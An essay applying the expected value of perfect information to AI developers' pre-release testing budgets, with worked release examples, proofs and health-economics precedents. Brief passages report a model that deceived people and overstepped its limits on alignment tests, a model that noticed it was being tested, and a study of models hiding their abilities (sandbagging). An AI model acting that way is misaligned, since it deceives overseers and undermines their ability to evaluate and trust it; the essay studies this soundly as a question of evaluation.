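# The expected value of perfect information as a ceiling on AI safety research spending

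## The release decision and the proposed ceiling

In decision theory, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected payoff of choosing after learning the truth, minus the expected payoff of the best choice made now. Research can at best reveal the truth, so its value to that choice cannot exceed the EVPI. Health economists have used it as a ceiling since around 2000, mostly to advise public agencies on which medical studies to fund.

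AI developers face a similar problem. They can test a new model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before releasing it, but the tests take money, staff and time, and there is no accepted way to decide how much testing is enough. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. EU law also requires proportionality, which means, among other things, that a burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), written after a series of workshops at the European Commission's AI Office, reports that regulators do not yet have a clear scientific method for judging when a testing requirement meets that standard.

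The EVPI may help a developer decide how much to spend on learning how risky a model is, because it is measured in dollars and can be compared with the cost of testing. Whether it can cap that spending depends on its inputs, which is easiest to see in a worked example.

### What a finding is worth

In an EVPI calculation, information has value only if it might change what somebody does. O'Reilly's *How Much Is It Worth to Know?*, a chapter of the textbook *Decision Analysis for Managers*, states that more information is worthless to a manager who has already decided. Scientific curiosity and peace of mind may also be good reasons to run a test, but the EVPI excludes them.

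An option is an action the decision-maker can take, and a state is the unknown fact on which the payoff depends. The net benefit of an option in a given state is its payoff there, with gains and losses measured in the same unit. In medicine that unit is usually money. For example, Meltzer, Hoomans and Chung (2011), in *Minimal Modeling Approaches to Value of Information Analysis for Health Research*, assign a dollar value to each year of healthy life that a treatment adds and subtract the treatment's costs. Prior probabilities are the chances that the decision-maker gives to each state on the evidence already available.

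A hypothetical developer has just finished training a model and can either release it or withhold it. The model is either safe or dangerous. Releasing it gains $400m if it is safe and loses $4bn if it is dangerous, while withholding it pays nothing either way. On the evidence so far, the developer puts the chance of danger at 5%. All of these figures are invented.

| | Model is safe (95%) | Model is dangerous (5%) | Expected net benefit |
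|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +$400m | −$4,000m | $180m |
| Withhold | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | +$400m (release) | $0 (withhold) | $380m |

Releasing today has an expected value of 0.95 × $400m − 0.05 × $4,000m = $180m. This is more than zero, so a developer that maximises expected net benefit releases, despite knowing there is a 5% chance of a $4bn disaster. Many people would call this reckless, and they may be right, depending largely on whether the $4bn covers everybody's losses or only the company's.

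Suppose instead that the developer could first consult a clairvoyant, a standard figure in the field, whom the University of Illinois' *Techniques for Engineering Decisions* lectures describe as an expert who is always correct. Ninety-five times in a hundred, the clairvoyant says "safe" and the developer releases, as it would have done anyway, so the answer adds no value. The other five times, the clairvoyant says "dangerous" and the developer withholds, avoiding a $4bn loss. The expected value of deciding with perfect information is therefore 0.95 × $400m = $380m, and the EVPI is $380m − $180m = $200m. Multiplying the chance of disaster by the loss avoided gives the same result, 0.05 × $4,000m = $200m. *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations* (Claxton, Eggington and colleagues, 2005) describes the EVPI in this second way, as the expected cost of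 uncertainty, which combines the chance that today's choice is wrong with what the error would cost.

Resolving uncertainty has no value if it cannot change the decision. If "dangerous" meant only an embarrassing fault, and a faulty model still earned $100m, the developer would still put the chance of a fault at 5%. But releasing would be the better choice in either case, so the EVPI would be zero. Claxton and colleagues note that, in medicine, another study may not be justified when a treatment is clearly worth its price, even if much about its costs and effects is unknown.

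Findings sometimes change a release decision. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model did badly on alignment tests. According to Jackson, it deceived people more readily than earlier models did and was more likely to overstep its limits to complete a task. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). Without those findings the model would presumably have shipped, so they had value in the sense used here. The real decision was more complicated than the table, because OpenAI could also delay and rework the model, and Jackson objected to a private company making the decision at all.

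### The proposal

The proposal being tested would set a ceiling of $200m on what the developer in the example spends to find out whether this model is dangerous.

The ceiling is a maximum, not a recommended budget. In this example, a $250m testing programme could not pay for itself whatever its results, while a $20m programme might or might not. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001) explain in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis* that an EVPI above the cost of a study is necessary but not sufficient for commissioning it. Meltzer and colleagues point out that such upper bounds are mostly informative when they are low, because an analyst usually cannot tell how far the true value of a particular study falls below the bound. Knowing that the ceiling is $200m therefore gives a developer very little help in deciding whether to run a $3m test.

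The bound already has at least one working use in machine learning, on a much smaller scale. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) considers how to choose among candidates of uncertain accuracy when each additional label (a data point with its correct answer attached) has a cost. The paper derives a limit on how much any further labels could improve the accuracy of the final choice. Once the next label costs at least that much, in the same units, buying it cannot produce a net gain. The limit grows in proportion to the number of times the choice will be used. The release decision needs the same kind of stopping rule, but the probability is far vaguer and the loss far larger.

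Mougan and colleagues would probably be wary of the proposal. They argue that no single metric can compare the informational value of different evaluations, since one test may reveal more about one side of a risk and less about another. The ceiling limits only total spending, so it doesn't require comparing tests. But their objection does apply to the earlier step of reducing everything that could go wrong with a model to a single probability (5%) and a single loss ($4bn).

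### From sampling theory to health budgets

The idea is older than AI safety and came from business statistics. In 1961 Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a book on the economics of sampling that dealt with questions such as whether a manufacturer should inspect ten more items from a batch before shipping it. According to the foreword, the aim was to provide analytic techniques for applying the modern theory of utility and subjective probability to such problems. Manning's *From inference to choice*, a chapter on the two men, dates modern Bayesian decision analysis to that book.

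Ronald Howard extended the argument in "Information Value Theory" (1966). Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures information by probabilities alone, and Howard objected that a decision-maker also needs to know what is at stake. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. Perfect information about the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as perfect information about the company's costs.

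Karl Claxton, an economist at the University of York, brought this thinking into the evaluation of medical treatments. *The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999), published in the *Journal of Health Economics*, argues that conventional tests of statistical significance should not decide which treatment patients get. A 2001 paper by Claxton and colleagues applies the argument to donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The drug's trial had followed patients for only 24 weeks and had collected no data on costs or quality of life, so the analysis had to rely on 13 clinical experts' guesses about how long the benefit lasted (78 weeks on average, with a very wide spread). On this approach, a health system should decide whether to adopt the drug by its expected net benefit, given what is already known. Uncertainty matters only to the separate decision of whether to pay for more research.

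The release decision raises the same two questions as the decision to adopt a drug, but it can be harder to reverse. A health service can often adopt a drug, commission a trial at the same time, and change its decision when the results arrive. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, so research can prevent the loss only if it is done before release.

What did the health agencies want from all this? Mainly a defensible way to spend a limited research budget. The British programme that commissions studies of health technologies was interested in getting the greatest return in health from its money, according to Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues (2004), in *A pilot study on the use of decision theory*. Each analysis in that pilot took about six weeks of one researcher's time, which is cheap next to a clinical trial. The 2005 pilot served NICE, the body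 that advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund. NICE's committees had been recommending further research without, in general, any formal analysis behind the recommendations. Claxton and colleagues recalculated six past appraisals and found EVPIs running from £2.8m, for a new method of cervical screening, to £865m, for the drug clopidogrel in stroke patients. The low figure was the more useful one, since it told NICE that an existing call for more research should not be a priority. (These totals add up the value over all the patients in England and Wales whose treatment a finding could inform. The developer in the example makes its decision once.)

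By 2020 the method had a good-practice task force. Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020) explain in *Value of information analysis for research decisions* that payers should care about the method because, with a fixed budget, a poor choice of treatment worsens other patients' health.

The closest precedent for the AI proposal comes from American drug regulation. A 1997 law required "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for economic claims about medicines but didn't explain what would count. Claxton and colleagues suggested that evidence is good enough once gathering more would cost more than it is worth. Under the AI proposal, a developer would apply nearly the same rule to safety claims about a model.

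### Parameters, weights and wizards

"Parameter" means different things in health economics and machine learning. Health economists use it for the unknown quantities in their calculations, while machine-learning researchers use it for the numbers inside a trained network. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses the second meaning when it defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. A developer knows all of its model's parameters in this second sense, but it does not know whether the model is dangerous, and reading the numbers does not settle that. Knowing them therefore does not give the developer perfect information or reduce its EVPI to zero. It is safer to call the economist's parameters "uncertain inputs" and the network's "weights". The first term is close to the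 "uncertain model inputs" of Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*.

The other distinction is between measurement research, which finds out how risky a model is without altering it, and mitigation research, which makes the model safer or creates a safer way to use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly separates risk assessment, which informs deployment decisions, from the technical work of building safer systems and controlling them in use. In decision analysis, O'Reilly pairs the clairvoyant, who answers a question for a fee, with a wizard who can perform one specific miracle. Here, the clairvoyant can only tell the developer that the model is dangerous, while the wizard can make it safe.

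The $200m is the most that perfect information about the model's safety would be worth to the company. It doesn't limit the value of work that makes the model safer, so it isn't a cap on the company's whole safety budget. Real projects often do both kinds of work. For example, a team that attacks a model to find its weaknesses will often also start to develop a fix.

### Two doubts

The first doubt is whether to base a budget on the value of perfect information about a trained model, since nobody can buy it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate how systems perform in the real world. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, starts from this finding. Some models can also tell when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites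 Apollo Research's evaluation of Claude 4.6, in which the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluators concluded their tests could not give reliable evidence of its actual alignment. However, an upper bound does not have to be reachable. If real tests provide less than perfect information, they are worth less than $200m, so the ceiling is too generous but still valid.

The second doubt is harder to dismiss because it concerns the state itself. The table treats "this model is dangerous" as a single fact that stays the same while the developer investigates and after release. But developers retrain deployed models and attach tools, memory and other software to them, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that the results of an evaluation may depend substantially on that configuration. A perfect answer in January about a model without internet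 access may no longer hold in March, after the developer has connected it. The effect on the ceiling is unclear, because an answer that is out of date within weeks is worth less than $200m, while one that also guides the next three releases could be worth more.

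## How the ceiling is calculated and why it holds

A changing model may undermine the $200m ceiling, depending on the assumptions behind it. The easiest way to find those assumptions is to prove that the ceiling holds, which requires writing the calculation in general form.

### The formulas

Let a stand for an option, θ (theta) for the unknown state, and NB(a, θ) for the net benefit of option a in state θ. E{ } means the expectation, an average over the states weighted by the decision-maker's probabilities. The symbol maxₐ means the highest value that any option on the list achieves. In nearly the same notation, Iskandar defines the EVPI as:

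EVPI = E{maxₐ NB(a, θ)} − maxₐ E{NB(a, θ)}

The two terms differ only in the order of choosing and averaging. The left term is the average value of the best option in each state, while the right term is the highest average value that any single option achieves across all states. In the example release decision, the terms are $380m and $180m.

Most real decisions involve more than one unknown, so θ is usually a whole list of uncertain inputs. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the value of learning some of them exactly, here called φ (phi), while the rest stay uncertain:

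EVPPI(φ) = E{maxₐ E(NB(a, θ) | φ)} − maxₐ E{NB(a, θ)}

The vertical bar means "given". The inner expectation averages over what the decision-maker still does not know after learning φ, and the outer one averages over the possible values of φ.

For example, suppose the model is dangerous only if it has some hazardous ability (a 25% chance) and its safeguards also fail (a 20% chance, independent of the ability). The chance of danger is still 5%. A developer that found the ability would face a 20% chance of danger and would withhold the model, while a developer that found no such ability could release it safely. Learning about the ability alone is therefore worth 0.75 × $400m − $180m = $120m. By the same reasoning, learning only whether the safeguards fail is worth 0.80 × $400m − $180m = $140m. These values add up to $260m, but learning both facts is worth only $200m, because learning either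 one is enough to avoid every disaster and the second mostly duplicates the first. A developer therefore can't divide the ceiling among its research teams by allotting each team its own EVPPI.

Real studies produce data instead of the truth. If Y is the data that a study of design d would produce, the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is:

EVSI(d) = E{maxₐ E(NB(a, θ) | Y)} − maxₐ E{NB(a, θ)}

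Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) point out in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* that the analyst calculates a study's expected value before any data exist. The analyst therefore needs a statistical model of the results the study would give in each possible state of the world. For a safety test, that means estimating how often a dangerous model would pass and how often a safe one would fail.

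Subtracting C(d), everything the study costs, gives the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS):

ENBS(d) = EVSI(d) − C(d)

For an AI developer, the cost of a study would include staff, computing and any profit lost from delaying the release. A study is worth running if its ENBS is positive. *Value of Information Analytical Methods* (Rothery, Strong and Koffijberg, 2020), the second report of the health economists' good-practice task force, covers the EVPI, EVPPI, EVSI and ENBS.

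Finally, the same finding may inform many decisions. The population EVPI is:

Population EVPI = EVPI × N, where N = n₀ + n₁/(1 + r) + n₂/(1 + r)² + …

Here n₀ is the number of decisions this year, n₁ the number next year and so on, for as long as the information stays useful, and r is the annual discount rate. N is 1 for the single release decision, but it can greatly raise the total when a decision is repeated. Philips, Claxton and colleagues (2006), in *Priority setting for research in health care*, studied a class of anti-clotting drugs for heart patients in Britain. The EVPI was only £43 per episode of illness, but it came to £20m with almost 60,000 new cases a year over an assumed ten years.

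### Why no study can be worth more

Suppose the developer commissions a study of any kind. To use its result, Y, the developer needs a rule, δ (delta), that assigns an option to every possible result, such as "release if the model passes, withhold if it fails". Iskandar writes the value of deciding after a study as the expected payoff of the best such rule, and the bound follows in three steps.

1. Whatever the rule picks is on the list of options, so in any state it cannot pay more than the best option on the list for that state: NB(δ(Y), θ) ≤ maxₐ NB(a, θ).
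2. Since this is true in every state and for every result, it is also true on average: E{NB(δ(Y), θ)} ≤ E{maxₐ NB(a, θ)}.
3. Step 2 applies to every rule, including the best one. Subtracting the value of deciding now, maxₐ E{NB(a, θ)}, from both sides leaves EVSI ≤ EVPI.

In the example, whatever rule the developer follows, it can earn at most $400m from a safe model and at most $0 from a dangerous one. Its average earnings therefore can't exceed $380m, so no study can add more than $200m to the $180m it already expects.

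The proof doesn't depend on how the study works, so it covers tests that nobody has invented yet. It also covers whole programmes of tests, because Y can stand for the results of fifty tests, even if the researchers chose some of them after seeing earlier results. The $200m therefore limits total spending.

By the same argument, a study whose data bear only on φ has a lower ceiling, the EVPPI of φ. *voi for Value of Information calculation* (Jackson 2024), a guide to the statistician Christopher Jackson's software, gives an example with a treatment whose effect and cost are both uncertain. Knowing the effect exactly is worth 0.082 units of net benefit. Ten observations of the effect are worth 0.074, a hundred are worth 0.081, and a thousand come within a fraction of a percent of the ceiling. The EVPI of the whole decision is about 0.48, but nearly all of that comes from the uncertain cost,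 so more observations of the effect can't come close to it.

The bound applies to expected value, which the decision-maker judges before the study. A study may turn out to be worth far more. A test that catches a dangerous model saves the developer $4bn, twenty times the ceiling, and a developer that had paid $250m for that test would feel it had got a bargain. But in 95 cases out of 100 there is nothing to catch, and the developer has to set the budget before it knows which case it is in.

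The value of a study also has a lower bound. Before its cost is subtracted, it cannot be negative if the decision-maker is free to ignore the study, because they can choose the same action whatever the result. If a worthless test failed half of all models at random, a developer that had bound itself to withhold any model that failed would cut its expected payoff from $180m to $90m, whereas a developer that could ignore the test would lose only the fee. Iskandar extends the lower bound to cautious decision-makers, who judge each option by the least favourable of several plausible probability distributions. They too cannot lose from free information that they may ignore, but Iskandar constructs a small case in which they lose if they have to act on it.

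### The EVPI as the smallest expected regret

The regret of an option in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus the option's own payoff. Health economists usually call this the opportunity loss. If M(θ) is the best payoff available in state θ, the regret of option a is D(a, θ) = M(θ) − NB(a, θ).

Since M(θ) does not depend on which option the decision-maker picks, subtracting the largest expected net benefit from E{M(θ)} is the same as finding the smallest expected gap. That gives a second formula for the EVPI, which Iskandar proves and uses throughout:

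EVPI = minₐ E{D(a, θ)}

| | Regret if safe (95%) | Regret if dangerous (5%) | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | $0 | $4,000m | $200m |
| Withhold | $400m | $0 | $380m |

The EVPI is the smallest expected regret among the options, here $200m rather than $380m. The expected regret of any single option is therefore a valid ceiling, though perhaps a loose one. An analyst who can work out only the regret of releasing still has an upper bound.

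Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano (2024) argue in *The value of perfect information for the problem* that the EVPI sets too high a price on information for one-off decisions. Their textbook example is a company that owns land with a one-in-four chance of oil. Drilling makes a $700,000 profit if there is oil and loses $100,000 if there is none, while selling the land brings in $90,000 either way. Drilling has the higher expected value, so the EVPI is the expected regret of drilling, 0.75 × $190,000 = $142,500. They consider it absurd to pay that much for a survey when drilling itself costs $100,000 and settles the question. They would cap the price at the lowest of three numbers: the EVPI, the loss to be avoided, and the best payoff available in the worst state. For the oil company, the cap is $90,000.

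This seems wrong, because drilling reveals whether the land is dry only after the chance to sell has gone. A manager who paid the full $142,500 and learned that the land was dry would sell it and end up $52,500 down, while one who drilled the same land without the survey would be $100,000 down. The proposed cap also gives a strange result for the release decision. The best payoff when the model is dangerous is the $0 from withholding it, so the developer should apparently pay nothing to avoid a 5% chance of losing $4bn. Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano are right that a company facing a single enormous gamble may not want to go by averages. But that is a reason to reconsider how the payoffs value a large loss, which an extra cap on the price of information does not address.

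### Calculating it by simulation

A small table is enough when there are only two states. Health economics models often have a dozen or more uncertain inputs that can each take any value in a range, so analysts use simulation. They draw a value for every input from its probability distribution, calculate the net benefit of each option, and repeat this thousands of times. The option with the highest average net benefit is the best choice given current information. For each draw, they then calculate how much more net benefit the decision-maker could have gained by knowing that draw's values in advance. The average of these gains is the EVPI.

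Eeren, Schawo and colleagues (2015), in *Value of Information Analysis Applied to the Economic Evaluation of Interventions*, did this for two Dutch programmes for young offenders. The Course House places several adolescents in a foster home for about ten months, with professional care close by, and costs €37,800 per adolescent. Functional Family Therapy lasts four to six months and costs €10,900. The researchers modelled 20 years of each adolescent's life in six-month steps, valued each year free of criminal activity at €71,700 and subtracted the costs. They ran the model 10,000 times and printed six of the runs.

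| Draw | Family therapy | Course House | Better programme | Regret of choosing Course House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €650,000 | €481,000 | Family therapy | €169,000 |
| 2 | €710,300 | €553,800 | Family therapy | €156,500 |
| 3 | €768,000 | €513,800 | Family therapy | €254,200 |
| 4 | €562,700 | €717,500 | Course House | €0 |
| 5 | €671,000 | €516,200 | Family therapy | €154,800 |
| 10,000 | €587,200 | €602,300 | Course House | €0 |
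| Average of all 10,000 | €618,700 | €641,200 | €687,200 if chosen afresh in each draw | €46,000 |

The Course House has the higher average, so it is the better choice on present evidence. Family therapy wins four of the six printed draws, but those six are not typical, and the Course House wins 57% of all 10,000. An official who knew the inputs in advance would choose the winner in every draw and average €687,200. The EVPI is the difference between that average and the Course House's, €687,200 − €641,200 = €46,000 per adolescent. The expected regret of choosing family therapy is €687,200 − €618,700 = €68,500, so the EVPI is again the smaller of the two expected regrets.

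About 825 Dutch adolescents a year were eligible. Eeren and colleagues assumed that the information would stay useful for five years and discounted the later years, which gave a total of 3,820 adolescents. (Counting the first year in full and discounting the rest at 4% a year reproduces this number.) Multiplying this total by €46,000 per adolescent gives about €176m, and they concluded that society should spend at most that much on reducing the uncertainty.

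They also calculated what it would be worth to know each group of inputs exactly. Knowing how adolescents in the Course House move in and out of crime would be worth €125m, knowing the same about family therapy €91m, and knowing the true cost of the Course House €28m. These add up to €244m, well over the €176m for knowing everything, as in the example of the hazardous ability and the safeguards. For most of the other groups, the value was zero.

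The arithmetic behind the €176m population EVPI is sound, but the result depends heavily on a very rough value for a crime-free year. Eeren and colleagues had no Dutch estimate of that value, so they used published estimates of what society would pay to prevent one crime and assumed that each offender commits one crime a year. Their figure of €71,700 is a plain average over 14 kinds of offence, so vandalism counts as much as murder. The population EVPI falls to €127m if a crime-free year is worth €39,000, and to €50m if it is worth €17,600. Eeren and colleagues acknowledge this and present the study as an illustration of the method. An AI developer will have much less evidence for putting a price on a catastrophe.

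Simulation itself adds little error in ordinary cases. In Jackson's example, where the exact EVPI can be worked out by hand, 10,000 draws give an estimate within 1% of it. But simulation can miss rare disasters. If a hazard has a one-in-100,000 chance of occurring, there is a 90% chance that none of 10,000 draws will include it. The analyst would then put the value of investigating that hazard at zero, however large the loss. Developers worried about rare catastrophes should calculate those branches separately instead of relying on random draws to include them.

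### What the proof depends on

The proof is short because the set-up does most of the work. It holds under six conditions.

- The list of options is fixed. Step 1 works only because whatever the rule picks is already on the list. Research that creates a new option, such as a filter that lets a dangerous model ship safely, can be worth more than the EVPI. Forgetting an existing option also gives the wrong number. Suppose the developer could release to vetted customers only, gaining $250m if the model is safe and losing $200m if it is dangerous. That is worth $227.5m today, more than a full release, so the ceiling falls from $200m to $152.5m. Philips and colleagues found that their EVPI changed considerably when they added another drug to the comparison.
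- Everyone concerned accepts one probability distribution. If the developer puts the chance of danger at 5% and its regulator puts it at 20%, the ceiling is $200m for one and $320m for the other, and the proof gives no reason to prefer either.
- The payoffs cover everyone who matters. The ceiling limits the value of research only to the people whose gains and losses are in the table. Eeren and colleagues, for example, left out the costs to victims of crime. The expected payoffs must also be finite, so the analyst can't enter any loss as infinite.
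- Neither the research nor the decision alters the state. The θ that the researchers measure has to be the θ that determines the payoff. Connecting a model to the internet after testing it can break this condition.
- The decision-maker takes the best available option, both now and after the study. Suppose a cautious developer would withhold the model unless somebody proved it safe. Perfect information would then improve its expected payoff by $380m, not $200m. However, it could have had $180m of that without any research, simply by releasing. In the opposite case, where a developer would ignore the findings, the ceiling still holds but the research is worth less or nothing.
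- The analyst knows how many decisions the findings will inform. If what the developer learns about this model also settles later releases, a ceiling calculated for one release is too low.

An AI developer is unlikely to meet all six conditions. The ceiling can still be useful when one is broken, because in some cases we know whether the error makes it too high or too low. For example, if a developer ignores its own findings, that can only make the ceiling too high.

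### A disagreement about how to read it

Even when the conditions hold, health economists disagree about what a funder can conclude from the EVPI. Thorn, Coast and Andronis (2016), in *Interpretation of the Expected Value of Perfect Information and Research Recommendations*, agree with Claxton and colleagues that an EVPI above the cost of the research is necessary but not sufficient to justify the research.

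Thorn and colleagues also looked at 86 published articles that calculated an EVPI in health care. Of these, 66 recommended further research, 13 advised against it and 7 made no recommendation. The size of the EVPI appeared to be a major influence on the advice. The disease, the funder and the country may also have influenced it, but none of these effects was statistically significant. Researchers typically did not recommend more research when the population EVPI was below about £1.48m.

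A general hurdle of this kind is hard to justify because studies differ so much in price. Eckermann, Karnon and Willan (2010) make this objection in *The Value of Value of Information*, arguing that the EVPI is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding whether further research is potentially worthwhile. The EVPI has to exceed the cost of the research, which can be anything from negligible to very large. If the EVPI is £1m, it may well be worth paying somebody £20,000 to reanalyse existing data, whereas an EVPI of £100m is too low if the only informative study would cost £150m.

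The two papers answer different questions, so they do not contradict each other. If a particular study with a cost of C is worthwhile, its EVSI is greater than C. The EVPI is at least as large as the EVSI, so it must also be greater than C. An EVPI above the cost is therefore necessary for that study, as Thorn and colleagues say. Eckermann and colleagues are asking about research in general, before anyone has chosen a study, when there is no C to compare with. For any positive threshold, a study could be cheap enough to be worth doing even if the EVPI is below that threshold. The only requirement that applies to every study with a cost is that the EVPI be more than zero. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size*, which concerns trials of alcohol treatment for people with HIV in East Africa, gives this version of the requirement.

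The ceiling in the release decision still holds despite this dispute, because it compares the EVPI with the cost of a specific programme. A $250m measurement programme is still a bad buy. But the developer shouldn't use EVPIs to rank its models for testing. One model might have a ceiling of $200m and no informative test at any reasonable price, while another has a ceiling of $10m and a good test for $50,000. Eckermann and colleagues recommend that funders estimate the EVSI of each possible design, subtract its expected cost and choose the design with the largest difference. To do this, a developer would need to estimate how often each test gives the wrong answer, which isn't necessary for calculating the EVPI.

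## What real tests are worth compared with perfect information

Suppose the developer has estimated those error rates for one test, which flags 80% of dangerous models but also 10% of safe ones. The test's EVSI, its value before costs, is easiest to work out by imagining 1,000 models like the one in the example, 50 of them dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Chance of danger after this result |
|---|---|---|---|
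| Test flags the model | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Model passes | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |

The developer releases the models that pass, as it would have done without the test. If it also released the 135 flagged models, the 95 safe ones would earn $38bn and the 40 dangerous ones would lose $160bn. Withholding all 135 therefore saves $122bn, or $122m per model tested. This is the EVSI, and it is 61% of the $200m ceiling. Of the remaining $78m, $40m is lost on dangerous models that pass and $38m on safe models that the developer withholds.

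The ceiling still holds, but a programme can fall below it and still be a bad purchase. A $150m programme that delivered exactly this test would be well under the $200m ceiling but would lose $28m on average.

The same calculation works for any test that flags dangerous models more often than safe ones. If s is the share of dangerous models it flags and f is the share of safe models it flags, then:

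EVSI = 0.05 × s × $4,000m − 0.95 × f × $400m = $200m × s − $380m × f

If the calculated value is negative, the EVSI is zero, because the developer can ignore the test. Each extra percentage point of dangerous models caught is worth $2m, while each extra percentage point of safe models wrongly flagged costs $3.8m. The second figure is larger because safe models are 19 times as common as dangerous ones.

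The ceiling does not include the cost of false alarms. If a safe release earned $800m instead of $400m, the EVPI would still be $200m, since perfect information would still prevent a 5% chance of losing $4bn. But withholding a safe model would cost twice as much, so the same test would be worth only $84m. Two release decisions with the same ceiling can therefore need quite different testing budgets.

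### When a test is worth nothing

With false alarms fixed at 10%, the formula becomes $200m × s − $38m, which reaches zero when s is 19%. Even a free test is worthless to this developer if it catches fewer than 19% of dangerous models.

A test that catches 15% of dangerous models, for example, flags them 1.5 times as often as safe ones. A flag is therefore evidence of danger, but it is too weak to change the developer's decision. It raises the chance of danger from 5% to 7.3%, which is still below the 9.1% at which releasing and withholding are equally good, so the developer releases the model. In this example, a test has value only if it flags dangerous models more than 1.9 times as often as safe ones.

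In 1984, Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* explains that, because free information never hurts, its marginal value must then rise over some range unless the information is useless. A small study can therefore be a waste of money even when a larger study of the same question would pay for itself.

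Repeating a test can produce the same pattern. Suppose the developer could run its 80% test several times, with independent errors each time.

| Runs of the test | Best rule | EVSI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Withhold if flagged | $122m |
| 2 | Withhold if flagged both times | $124m |
| 3 | Withhold if flagged at least twice | $169m |

The second run adds only about $2m. If the two runs disagree, the chance of danger is 8.6%, just below the break-even point, so the developer releases. The third run breaks the tie and adds $44m. A manager who judged the programme by the second run alone would cancel it too early.

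Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, point out that the original theorem assumes a finite number of states and possible test results, which excludes most analyses of how much information to buy. They give conditions under which the theorem holds more widely. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition that depends only on how the test results relate to the truth, whatever the decision-maker's preferences. Whether returns diminish also depends on how information is measured. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that one natural way of measuring the amount of information gives diminishing returns everywhere, while another almost never does.

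A cheap first test can therefore be useful to a developer. If the developer had initially put the chance of danger at one in eleven, where releasing and withholding the model have equal expected value, any test that flagged dangerous models more often than safe ones would have had some value.

### Why knowing the weights is not enough

The developer knows every weight, and the weights and the software that runs the model together determine how likely the model is to give any particular reply to any input. It may therefore seem strange for the developer to pay for tests.

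Standard decision theory makes this puzzle worse because it usually assumes that anyone who knows a set of facts also knows everything that follows from them. But a chess player can know all the rules, which determine whether White can force a win, without knowing whether White can.

A developer generally has to run a model on an input to find out what the model does with it, and there are far too many inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences of 100 words. Danger also depends on facts outside the weights, such as who will use the model and which tools they will connect to it. Running the model on a set of inputs is therefore an experiment in the statistician's sense, and the developer has to generalise from a sample.

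Researchers who study the internals of networks hope to find a shortcut but don't yet have a dependable one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blinded trial of models that might be hiding their abilities. Testers with access to the models' internals judged only one of five models correctly, and two of five when they could also train the models.

### How many clean trials it takes

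Sampling has a limit that is easy to calculate. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of uses. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the usual reference is Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still plausibly be 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. Even that rate would produce 100 failures a day in a service handling 100 million conversations a day.

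For small samples, the exact numbers are close to the rule. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, calculates that a company can conclude its controls stop at least 95% of unsafe requests if they stop all 59 that it plants as a test. If the controls miss one, the company must plant 93. Waiting for unsafe requests to arrive naturally takes much longer. If 1% of traffic is unsafe, the company needs 7,211 requests for a 95% chance of seeing 59 unsafe ones.

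AI developers can now test models on very large samples of conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method that OpenAI has used on its GPT-5 models. Testers take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks for misbehaviour. But Williams and colleagues concede that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

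The chance that it appears is about 9.5%. Suppose that "dangerous" in the example means a model that fails this often, that safe models never fail in this way, and that the grader makes no mistakes. The simulation then catches 9.5% of dangerous models with no false alarms, so it's worth $19m. It has value even though its catch rate is well under the 19% threshold, because that threshold applied to a test with 10% false alarms, whereas here a single failure proves that a model is dangerous. If the grader wrongly flagged 5% of safe models, the simulation would be worth almost nothing.

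This kind of sampling also avoids the Radner–Stiglitz problem. The first simulated conversation is worth $20 (a one-in-10-million chance of a $200m benefit), and the value of each further one falls smoothly. After 30 million conversations, the simulation would catch 95% of dangerous models and be worth $190m, and the last conversation would still be worth about $1. If running and grading a conversation costs less than that, the developer should run more.

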